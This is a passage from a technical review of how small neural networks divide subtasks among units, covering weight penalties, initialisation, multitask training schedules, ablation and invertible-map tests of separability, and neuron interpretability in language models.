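This solution is also almost always the only one, so the starting weights no longer influence the result. Nakhleh and colleagues got three different curves when they trained three networks on the same five points. After they added a second output with random labels, all three runs gave the straight-line solution for the first output.

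I don't expect this to carry over to parity. With many input bits, a unit's bend also has a direction, and subtasks that depend on different bits need different directions. A CMSP network also has only one output, so each unit in its last hidden layer has a single outgoing weight and can't be shared in the theorem's sense. The argument does apply to first-layer units, which feed many second-layer units, but a unit can do that without serving many subtasks.

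The group-lasso penalty on the CMSP networks also increases with the length of each unit's whole weight vector, so its success in removing one family of subtasks doesn't show that it would divide units between two families during joint training.

### An L1 penalty in the five-rule network

Shi and colleagues also tested how weight penalties affect specialisation in their five-rule arithmetic network. They added the average absolute weight in each weight matrix to the loss, multiplied by a strength, and trained 30 networks at each setting. A strength of 5 on their plotted scale is a coefficient of 1 in the loss. They measured how each of the network's 194,700 weights affected each rule.

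On their concentration score M, a weight that affects two rules equally scores 0.375, and one with 95% of its effect on one rule and 5% on another scores about 0.88. The penalty raised M most in the deepest block of weights, which leads into the last hidden layer:

| Strength of L1 penalty | Median M, deepest block | Effective number of rules affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.481 | 1.7 |
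| 5 | 0.883 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.874 | 1.1 |

In the middle block, the median rose from 0.375 to 0.440 at strength 1 and reached intermediate values at higher strengths, while the first block stayed weakly specialised. Shi and colleagues took these medians from a gradient estimate, which they used to follow the networks through training. Direct ablation of single weights gave similar results, with M rising in the second and third blocks between strengths 0 and 5 and then levelling off.

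These scores are for weights, but in the deepest block they also indicate how dedicated the units are. A weight into the last hidden layer can affect the outputs only through the unit it feeds. If the output layer is linear, all of that unit's incoming weights must therefore split their effects among the rules in the same proportions, which depend on the unit's outgoing weights. A score near 0.88 then means that most of the important units in the last hidden layer are close to dedicated. We can't conclude the same for earlier layers, where a signal can reach the outputs by many routes.

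Longer training also made the network much more specialised. At strength 5, the median in the deepest block rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.883 after 5,000.

### How the selection of weights affects the score

Counting a weight's effect on a rule only if the weight ranks in the top quarter for that rule can make it look much more specialised than it is. Suppose a weight's effects on the five rules are in the proportions 30, 28, 22, 12 and 8, but it ranks in the top quarter only for the first two. Its specialisation score is 0.05 when all five effects are counted and 0.38 when only those two are.

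A quarter of the weights always qualify by rank, but Shi and colleagues also discard weights whose effect is practically zero. A strong penalty creates many such weights, so the final selection can be much smaller than a quarter.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the weights selected for one rule were enough to apply it. They kept those weights, zeroed all the others, and compared accuracy with that of the full network. Without a penalty, the selected weights only partly preserved accuracy on their rule. With a penalty of strength 1, they preserved much more of it, although they still made up about a quarter of the network. At strength 5, far fewer weights were selected, and accuracy stayed close to the full network's on the chosen rule but fell on the other rules. The pattern also appeared with logical rules, with pairs of digit images and in a small transformer.

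This tests whether the selected weights are sufficient for a rule, not whether they are necessary. In the four-unit network with a copy of unit 2, unit 2 is sufficient for B because the network still gets every answer on B right when we keep only that unit and zero everything else. But it isn't necessary, since the copy takes over if we zero only unit 2. To test necessity in the five-rule network, we would have to remove a rule's selected weights and leave the rest. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that scoring weights one at a time can miss redundant pathways.

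Their accuracy measure also counts individual output bits and doesn't correct for guessing, so a drop to half the original accuracy on another rule could mean a total loss of skill.

Shi and colleagues also found that the selected parts can work outside their usual setting. They fed the output of the addition weights into the multiplication weights to compute a(a+b), without retraining. They also computed it as a² + ab, using the squaring, multiplication and addition weights. Both versions recovered much of the accuracy, and at strengths 5 and 10 they matched or beat the full network. The intact network may compute a(a+b) differently, since it has its own weights for that rule.

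### Why L1 and not L2?

At strength 5, Shi and colleagues compared L1 with a penalty on squared weights (L2) and one on the square roots of absolute weights. L2 produced lower concentration in the deeper blocks, larger selections and less accurate subnetworks than the other two. We would expect this because L2 penalizes faint connections less. L1, like the group lasso, can also reduce weights to exactly zero, which L2 rarely does.

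However, penalties set to the same strength can penalize the same weight by different amounts. A weight of 0.1 adds 0.32 to the square-root penalty, 0.1 to L1 and 0.01 to L2. A stronger L2 penalty might have narrowed the gap, so comparing penalties at equal accuracy would be fairer.

Shi and colleagues suggest that specialisation appears late in the network because early layers work on inputs that all five rules need, and the features in those layers are too strongly correlated for a penalty to separate. The separate output blocks probably contribute too, because a unit near the outputs can become dedicated by losing its connections to four of the blocks. A CMSP network has no such blocks, so there is no reason to assume its last layer would be the most specialised.

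A penalty can also depend on where units are. Brain-inspired modular training places each unit in space and penalizes longer connections more. *Growing Brains* applied it to a recurrent network learning a set of compositional tasks. Units with similar functions ended up close together and connected to one another, and the network balanced performance and sparsity better than it did when trained with plain L1 or no penalty.

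### Starting weights

Two networks trained with the same penalty on the same data can still differ in how they use their units. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, studied the effect of starting weights by training one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest case, the teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two. The student could specialise, using one unit and leaving the other inactive, or it could duplicate the teacher's unit in both of its own.

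Earlier research found that students with sigmoidal units specialised while students with ReLU units did not, and attributed the difference to the activation function. Jarvis and colleagues chose starting weights that made a ReLU student specialise and kept a sigmoidal one from specialising. They varied the size of the incoming weights, the size of the outgoing weights, and how unequal the two outgoing weights were. This inequality had the largest effect on specialisation for both kinds of unit.

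They explain the result with a simpler network of two linear units, which race to learn the same task. Each unit has an imbalance, its squared outgoing weight minus the squared length of its incoming weights. A unit's learning speed depends on

k = √(4s² + imbalance²)

where s is the strength of the relationship between inputs and labels. If s is 1, a balanced unit has k = 2 and a unit with an imbalance of 3 has k = 3.6. The faster unit can finish before the slower one has really started, and then the slower one has nothing left to learn.

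Gradient descent with small steps leaves the imbalance between each unit's incoming and outgoing weights unchanged, so the starting weights influence the network throughout training. Weight decay would gradually remove this imbalance, because the penalty is lowest when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. The theory therefore applies best to training without weight decay.

The student has only one task so far, so a specialised unit in this sense isn't yet a dedicated one. Jarvis and colleagues then train the student on a second task, with a new set of outgoing weights. If one unit is idle, the student can use it for the second task, so that each task has its own unit. If both units already serve the first task, the student reuses both and partly forgets what it had learned. Even when one unit is idle, the student can end up reusing the occupied one if the new outgoing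 weights start out large and unequal.

These experiments used random inputs and very few units. Jarvis and colleagues also trained a deeper network to compress pictures of simple shapes. Smaller starting weights in the early layers and larger ones in the last layer made its units separate the properties of the shapes better, with about the same reconstruction error.

The activation function may still matter with standard starting weights, since Saha and colleagues' softplus networks divided two cognitive tasks between units and their tanh networks did not.

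### How much overlap would chance produce?

The accidental overlap that *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes also comes from the starting weights. If each of n features settles on one of m units at random, the expected number of overlapping pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2m

As a rough example, suppose the first layer of a CMSP network has 128 units and each of the six atomic subtasks relies on three of them, chosen at random. Each family of three subtasks accounts for nine of these choices, which makes 9 × 9 = 81 pairs across the two families. Each pair has a 1/128 chance of being the same unit, so the average number of overlaps between families is 81/128, or about 0.63. Roughly half of such networks would have at least one unit that serves both families. Doubling the width would halve the expected number of overlaps.

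Chance alone could therefore explain why Michaud and colleagues found some seeds entangled and others separable. It is a poor explanation for units that matter to almost every subtask, because under the same assumptions fewer than one network in a thousand would have a first-layer unit used by four of the six atomic subtasks. The units with high scores on most of the eight subtasks probably have another cause, such as a computation the subtasks share or a position near the output.

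Penalties don't necessarily prevent two features from sharing a unit by chance. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a sparsity penalty or noise can preserve the arrangement that chance produced. A penalty that concentrates each feature on one unit will concentrate two features on the same unit if both started out strongest there.

### Using two subtasks at once

A shared unit does no harm unless the network must use it for two different answers at once. The second hand-built network uses units P, Q and R to count for every subtask. If it had separate outputs for A and B, an input with both control bits on could have one relevant bit on for A and two for B. The counting units would then receive a total of 3 and give the answer 1, which is right for A and wrong for B. Training on such inputs would favour separate counters.

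CMSP composites don't create this pressure. Their label is the parity of all the relevant bits together, so shared counters still give the right answer if there are enough of them. The two-family experiment also had no inputs that combined the families.

Research on human multitasking led Musslick and colleagues to the same distinction. *Geometry of Shared Representations* (Henselman-Petrusek, Segert and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with coloured words. A network can respond to either the colour or the word, by either speaking or pointing, which makes four tasks. If it is trained on one task at a time, it tends to develop one representation of colour for both speaking and pointing, so training on either task helps the other. But it then can't name a colour and point to a word at once, because the colour also affects the pointing and the word also affects the speech. Networks trained to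 do both at once develop separate representations for each task and take longer to learn.

Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues tested this with ten variants of a small network. For each variant, they trained ten networks to perform tasks one at a time and ten to perform them simultaneously. They could identify the type of training with over 95% accuracy from how much the tasks' average activity patterns overlapped. In the example networks they plotted, the mean squared error on five simultaneous tasks was 0.31 to 0.33 when the patterns overlapped and 0.01 to 0.06 when they were separate.

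They didn't ablate any units. If the explanation is right, ablating a colour unit should damage both colour tasks in a network trained on single tasks, but only one of them in a network trained to perform tasks simultaneously.

### The order of training

Lesion experiments support a role for the training schedule. *What Matters in Branch Specialization?* (2021) describes networks with two branches that join only at the output. The networks had to report properties of a striped patch, such as its angle, size or average colour. The researchers silenced one branch at a time.

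When two identical branches learned angle and size together, they usually divided the work, although both sometimes contributed to the angle task. The researchers then alternated between the tasks, using a method that protects weights important to the task not currently in training. The mean squared errors on the angle task, averaged over five seeds, were:

| Schedule | Intact | Less important branch silenced | More important branch silenced | Both silenced |
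|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch after every epoch | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.3392 | 0.3392 |
| Switch after every ten epochs | 0.0835 | 0.1247 | 0.2453 | 0.3397 |

One branch did the whole task with rapid switching, but both branches contributed with longer blocks. The intact network was also much worse at the task with longer blocks, so some of the spread across branches may reflect incomplete learning.

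Rapid switching trains one task at a time, yet it led to separation here, which seems to conflict with the colour-word result. The angle and size tasks may have had less worth sharing because they depend on different properties of the picture, whereas naming a colour and pointing to a colour need the same information.

Architecture can determine whether a network shares its units or dedicates them before training starts. In another experiment, the network had a convolutional branch, which suits edge detection, and a fully connected branch, which suits averaging. In all ten seeds, the convolutional branch handled the angle task and the fully connected branch handled the colour task. This is a clean double dissociation, but the experimenters had built the difference between the branches into the design.

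Changing how much each task counted in the loss didn't alter this division. In the five-rule network, Shi and colleagues made one rule count five times as much as the others, and the effect depended on the rule. Emphasising ab or a(a+b) raised average accuracy on all five rules. Emphasising a² or b² helped that rule but hurt the others, and the weights selected for that rule were less specific to it. Giving a subtask priority therefore doesn't reliably give it more units of its own.

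### Too few units for the tasks

Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, found that a shortage of units can make a network more modular, although one might expect it to force more sharing. They trained recurrent networks on up to 20 cognitive tasks and measured modularity by how much more strongly units connect within groups than their total connection strengths would predict. Among networks with 25 or 16 units, those that had to learn more tasks were more modular, but modularity did not depend on the number of tasks in networks with 64 or 32 units.

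*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, a later study by Wu, Gu and others, also reports that learning several tasks increases modularity, especially when the tasks exceed the network's capacity. Modularity was highest when the network learned the tasks incrementally. Adding connections gradually may have a similar effect. In the 2024 study, networks that gained connections during training became more modular than networks that had the same number from the start.

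However, a modular pattern of connections doesn't imply dedicated units. A tightly connected group could carry out a process that many tasks use, and ablating one of its units would then impair performance on many tasks. Wu and Gu suggest that modularity may allow a network to reuse limited circuits. The smallest networks also performed worse, so some of them may have been modular without having learned all their tasks.

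### Is any spread of damage typical?

Whether units in a small network are shared can depend on how it was trained, so any claim that they are "typically" shared should describe the training. In the five-rule network, changing one penalty coefficient reduced the effective number of rules affected in the deepest block from 2.4 to 1.1, with the architecture and rules unchanged. Training without a penalty isn't a natural baseline, since some standard training algorithms apply weight decay by default.

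Networks trained with the same setup can still differ from seed to seed, and a few seeds may not reveal this. If 30% of seeds lead to entangled subtasks, there is about a 17% chance that none of five seeds will do so. With 30 seeds, the chance is about 2 in 100,000. Michaud and colleagues used five seeds at each width, which is enough to show that outcomes vary but too few to estimate how often each one occurs.

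Ablating single units can have different effects in networks that behave the same. Shenouda and colleagues reduced the last hidden layer of a trained image classifier from 512 units to 99 by recalculating its outgoing weights. Accuracy went from 93.91% to 93.90%, and the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises, barely changed. Ablating units one at a time would probably do more damage per unit in the narrower network.

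## Can subtasks be separable when no single unit is dedicated to one?

Two subtasks can be completely separable in a network where ablating any single unit damages both. This happens when each subtask uses its own fixed combination of the same units. Ablating one unit then removes part of both combinations, but removing one whole combination damages only the subtask that uses it.

### Two units and a rotation

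Two units are enough to show this. The network has separate outputs for subtasks A and B and must answer both on every input. The correct answers are u for A and v for B. Each is either 1 or −1, and neither depends on the other. One unit carries their sum and the other their difference:

h₁ = u + v

h₂ = u − v

The outputs recover the two answers:

output A = (h₁ + h₂)/2 = u

output B = (h₁ − h₂)/2 = v

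There are four possible inputs. Here are the activities on each, along with the outputs after zeroing unit 1:

| u | v | h₁ | h₂ | Output A without unit 1 | Output B without unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing unit 1 makes the network get both subtasks wrong whenever u and v are equal. The squared error on each subtask is 1 for that half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, so the average damage to each is 0.5. Zeroing unit 2 does the same damage when u and v differ.

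If we plot the activities as a point, with h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical axis, changing u moves the point along one diagonal and changing v moves it along the other. The diagonals are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts each answer on its own axis.

To remove A's diagonal, we subtract the average of the two activities from both of them. The average is u, which leaves h₁ = v and h₂ = −v. Output A is then always 0, while output B is still v. Removing B's diagonal has the opposite effect:

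| Removed | Damage to A | Damage to B | Effective number of subtasks damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A's direction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B's direction | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both units count as shared because they mix two unrelated computations. The counting units P, Q and R in the second hand-built parity network are also shared, but because they do the same computation for every subtask.

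Deleting either unit damages A, so pruning units alone can't remove B and keep A intact. But if we first remove B's direction, both units have activity u, and we can then delete one and double the other's outgoing weight to A. The parity networks that Michaud and colleagues called entangled might also be separable this way, since their test only removed whole units.

### Directions that are not perpendicular

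A rotation can't always separate two computations. Take another pair of units:

h₁ = u + 0.8v

h₂ = 0.6v

The outputs are h₁ − (4/3)h₂ for A and h₂/0.6 for B, which again give u and v. Zeroing unit 1 damages only A. Zeroing unit 2 sets output B to 0 and leaves output A at u + 0.8v, so the damage is 1 to B and 0.64 to A.

Rotating the axes doesn't solve this, because rotated axes stay perpendicular, and the direction we can remove without hurting B is about 37 degrees from the one we can remove without hurting A. We need a map with non-perpendicular axes, which can remove v from both units and leave h₁ = u and h₂ = 0. The damage is then 0 to A and 1 to B.

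Slanted axes require stretching the space more in some directions than in others. The condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest. It is 1 for a rotation and 3 for the map in this example. If the two directions were only one degree apart, it would be about 115, and the map would depend on a tiny difference between two nearly identical signals, so it makes sense to limit the condition number when searching for separable computations.

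### Testing for separable directions

Saha and colleagues searched for such directions in recurrent networks with 256 units. For each pair of tasks, they fitted a map that converts the 256 activities into 256 new coordinates, divided into a block for each task and a residual block for everything else. They compared three kinds of map:

- A regrouping only reorders the units, so each block is a set of units.
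- A rotation makes each coordinate a combination of units, along perpendicular directions.
- A bounded invertible map also allows slanted directions, up to a limit on the condition number.

They fitted each map so that a linear readout could produce the answers to each of the two tasks from that task's block alone. They then ran the network on new trials. At every time step, they converted the activities to the new coordinates, zeroed one block, converted the result back and let the network continue.

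They scored the result with a double dissociation index (DDI):

DDI = max(0, smaller on-target drop − larger off-target drop)

The on-target drop is the accuracy lost on a task when its own block is removed, and the off-target drop is the accuracy lost on the other task. A high score requires both removals to reduce accuracy substantially on the block's own task and only a little on the other.

The simpler of their two experiments used a context-dependent task. On each trial, the network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue for which one to report. Average accuracy over ten tanh networks, with an invertible map, was:

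| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual block | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The on-target drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the off-target drops are 3.6 and 2.6. The DDI computed from these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This is high relative to the maximum, which is about 0.37 unless accuracy falls below the 50% expected from guessing.

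Regroupings and rotations scored close to zero on this task at every block size Saha and colleagues tried, from 2 to 50 coordinates. The invertible map's score rose with block size up to about 15 coordinates and then levelled off.

Removing the residual block lowered performance on both decisions by about 15 points (last row of the table), so these networks have separable parts for motion and colour as well as a part that both decisions need.

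Saha and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They used regression to find the direction that best predicts the motion evidence and the one that best predicts the colour evidence. Each direction accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in its kind of evidence, but removing either one lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore carry a lot of information about a decision without being necessary for it, just as a highly selective unit can.

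### Softplus and tanh networks

The second experiment used the 11-task networks described earlier, which were more than 95% accurate on every task. The main comparison was between responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus (Anti) and choosing the stronger of two stimuli (DM1). The DDI scores were:

| How the activity was divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units, sorted by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
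| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, the units already showed the separation well. In the tanh network, sorting the units by fractional task variance did not help to show it, and a search for a better grouping raised the score only to 0.08, but rotation revealed a separation that no grouping of units had shown.

The softplus scores are close to the practical maximum. A response counted as correct if it was within π/5 radians of the target on either side, which covers a fifth of the circle. A network answering at random would therefore be right 20% of the time, so a drop in accuracy much larger than 0.8 would require systematically wrong answers.

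The zero for tanh units is harder to interpret, because the index can't go below zero. The DDI would be 0 if every drop were 40 points, and also if the off-target drops were far larger than the on-target ones, so it doesn't separate these two quite different failures.

A low score also doesn't prove that two tasks are inseparable. Every rotation is an allowed invertible map, so the best invertible map can't be worse than the best rotation. Yet in the softplus network, the fitted invertible map scored slightly lower than the fitted rotation, so the fitting procedure missed a better solution.

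The scores for invertible maps may also be somewhat inflated, since they match the best results over all block sizes and condition-number limits that Saha and colleagues tested. They report how much the scores varied between networks for the context-dependent task, but not for Anti and DM1.

One likely reason the activation function makes such a difference is that a softplus unit can output almost nothing during a task, while a tanh unit whose activity barely varies may still send a strong constant signal.

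A tanh unit's output is near zero only when its input is near zero, which is also where the output is most sensitive to changes in that input. Ablating a tanh unit that is mainly useful for one task can therefore easily disturb another.

Tanh is also nearly linear for small inputs, both negative and positive, so tanh units can carry sums and differences like those in the two-unit example. A softplus unit can represent a negative signal only as a drop below some positive level.

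The experiments don't show how much each of these properties contributes. Constant signals might explain part of the improvement from rotation, because a rotation can leave them in the residual block, while zeroing a unit always removes its constant signal. Repeating the unit ablations with mean replacement would help test this.

### Tasks that share a computation

Rotation and slanted directions didn't separate every pair of tasks. Saha and colleagues also compared DM1 with two tasks that overlap with it. One adds a delay between the two stimuli, so the network must also remember the first. The other presents stimuli on two input channels and requires the network to ignore one of them. The best scores for any invertible map were:

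| Task compared with DM1 | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Anti | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| Comparison across a delay | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| Comparison on one of two channels | 0.048 | 0.002 |

This is to be expected if the delayed task needs everything that DM1 needs, because any damage to DM1 would then also damage the delayed task. For the same reason, an atomic parity subtask and its composite can't show a double dissociation if the network reuses the atomic parity.

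Part of the delayed task could still be separable. Removing the network's memory of the first stimulus might severely impair the delayed task and leave DM1 intact. But this would be a single dissociation, and the DDI would still be zero. For example, if removing the comparison lowers accuracy on both tasks by 70 points, and removing the memory lowers it by 70 points on the delayed task only, the DDI is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.

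### Could the fitted map create the separation?

A flexible enough map could make almost any two tasks look separable. Two sets of 15 directions chosen at random in a 256-dimensional space almost certainly have no direction in common, so some map with slanted axes can remove one set and leave the other untouched. Separating two tasks this way might therefore show only that they produce different patterns of activity, not that the network has a separate mechanism for each.

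Saha and colleagues ran two controls on the ten context-dependent networks. For each fitted map, they generated 100 random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching but different orientations. They also refitted the map five times per network after shuffling the correct answers for motion and colour:

| Map | Average DDI |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the true answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same stretching | 0.0009 |
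| Fitted to shuffled answers | 0.010 |

No control map scored as high as the fitted map in the same network. The random maps are a weak test, since a map fitted to the tasks should beat one that isn't. The shuffled answers are more useful because they show that fitting alone doesn't produce a separation. But shuffling also removes any real relationship between the activity and the answers, so there is little left to fit.

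The overlapping tasks are a better control because the maps had the same freedom and the true answers to learn from, but still failed. Similarly, in a test on an image model, the method could separate an image's content from its artistic style, but not its exact content from the digit it showed. That second separation should be impossible, because the exact content determines the digit.

None of this rules out the objection for tasks that use one mechanism but produce different activity. Networks with a known design would be a stricter test. In the second hand-built parity network, P, Q and R have the same range of activities for every subtask, so no map of those three units could separate A from B. The first layer of the same network has separate units for each subtask, so the method should succeed there. Harder cases would lie between these two, such as a shared counter whose activity shifts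 by a different constant for each subtask.

The objection applies less to rotations, which don't stretch the space, so the tanh network's score of 0.37 for Anti and DM1 doesn't depend on extreme stretching. In the context-dependent task, only the invertible maps succeeded, so the evidence for separation is weaker there.

### Shared motifs

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo describe multitask networks in terms of reusable parts called dynamical motifs. Each motif is a pattern of activity over time that carries out a particular computation, such as holding a stimulus in memory, and several tasks can use the same one. Lesioning one cluster of units in their networks hurt only the tasks with a delayed response.

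On the main points, this account agrees with the finding that tasks are separable. In both, the network is modular, but each task need not have its own units. Saha and colleagues say their tanh result confirms the 2024 paper's hypothesis that such networks have functional structure "not aligned to unit axes". Reuse also explains the results for overlapping tasks. If DM1 and its delayed version compare stimuli with the same motif, they shouldn't show a double dissociation.

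Saha and colleagues look for a part that belongs to one task rather than another, while Driscoll and colleagues look for a part that does one kind of computation, whichever tasks need it. The DDI can't show which description is better, because each score covers only two tasks. Saha and colleagues report three of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 tasks. The directions they assign to Anti might also be essential for several of the other nine tasks. To find out, one could build a damage table with a row for each block of directions and a column for each of the 11 tasks.

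### One job is not one subtask

Some researchers have recently argued that looking beyond single units is often unnecessary, at least in language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He cautions that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

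Ablation supports part of this case. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model each time it processed a text, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a neuron matters mostly on the inputs where it is strongly active. It doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are unnecessary, because different activations are weak on different texts. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though they acknowledge that some have unrelated roles.

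A neuron with one job can still serve many subtasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study published by Anthropic, give a good example from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron adds the name "John" when the model is asked about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and also when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its job is the same both times, but a damage table with columns for computer security and the Bible might show damage in both. (It might also show none, since Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.)

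The counting unit P in the hand-built parity network is a simpler case. It only adds up the relevant bits, and ablating it damages every subtask. Image models have similar units. Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons in an early image model that each detect a particular pose in cars, dogs and other objects, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*.

The reverse is also possible. A unit could have two roles, carrying one of A's task bits on some inputs and A's final answer on others, but ablating it would damage only A.

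A neuron could contribute to one subtask when its activity is positive and to an unrelated subtask when it is negative. Counted separately, each pole would have a single job, but the neuron would not be dedicated to either subtask, and zeroing it would remove both jobs. Ablating a neuron could therefore damage two unrelated subtasks even if every pole in the network had only one job.

The number of neurons counted as having one job also depends heavily on the method. In 2023, Cammarata's team could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times's *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The model is the same, so the increase must come from better tools, different criteria or both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports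 an objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. Nanda also worries that neurons with clear individual meanings could do something unexpected in combination.

Findings about language models suggest that the kind of mixing in the two-unit example is uncommon among their hidden neurons. A neuron always pushes later activity along one fixed direction, and its activity determines only the size and sign of the push (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). In the two-unit example, unit 1's direction includes both outputs, so it contributes to both answers whenever it is active. Shone and Dunlap found that language-model neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

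This doesn't contradict the results for tanh networks, or even Saha and colleagues' results for language models. They separated grammar from meaning far better with rotations and invertible maps than by regrouping coordinates. But they analysed the model's overall representation near its last layer, not the hidden neurons inside its MLPs, and they tested the separation by retrieving similar sentences, not by ablation. An MLP applies its activation function to each hidden neuron separately, so there is some reason to expect a computation to line up with individual neurons. No such function acts on the separate coordinates of the overall representation, so a computation there can just as easily lie along a combination of them.
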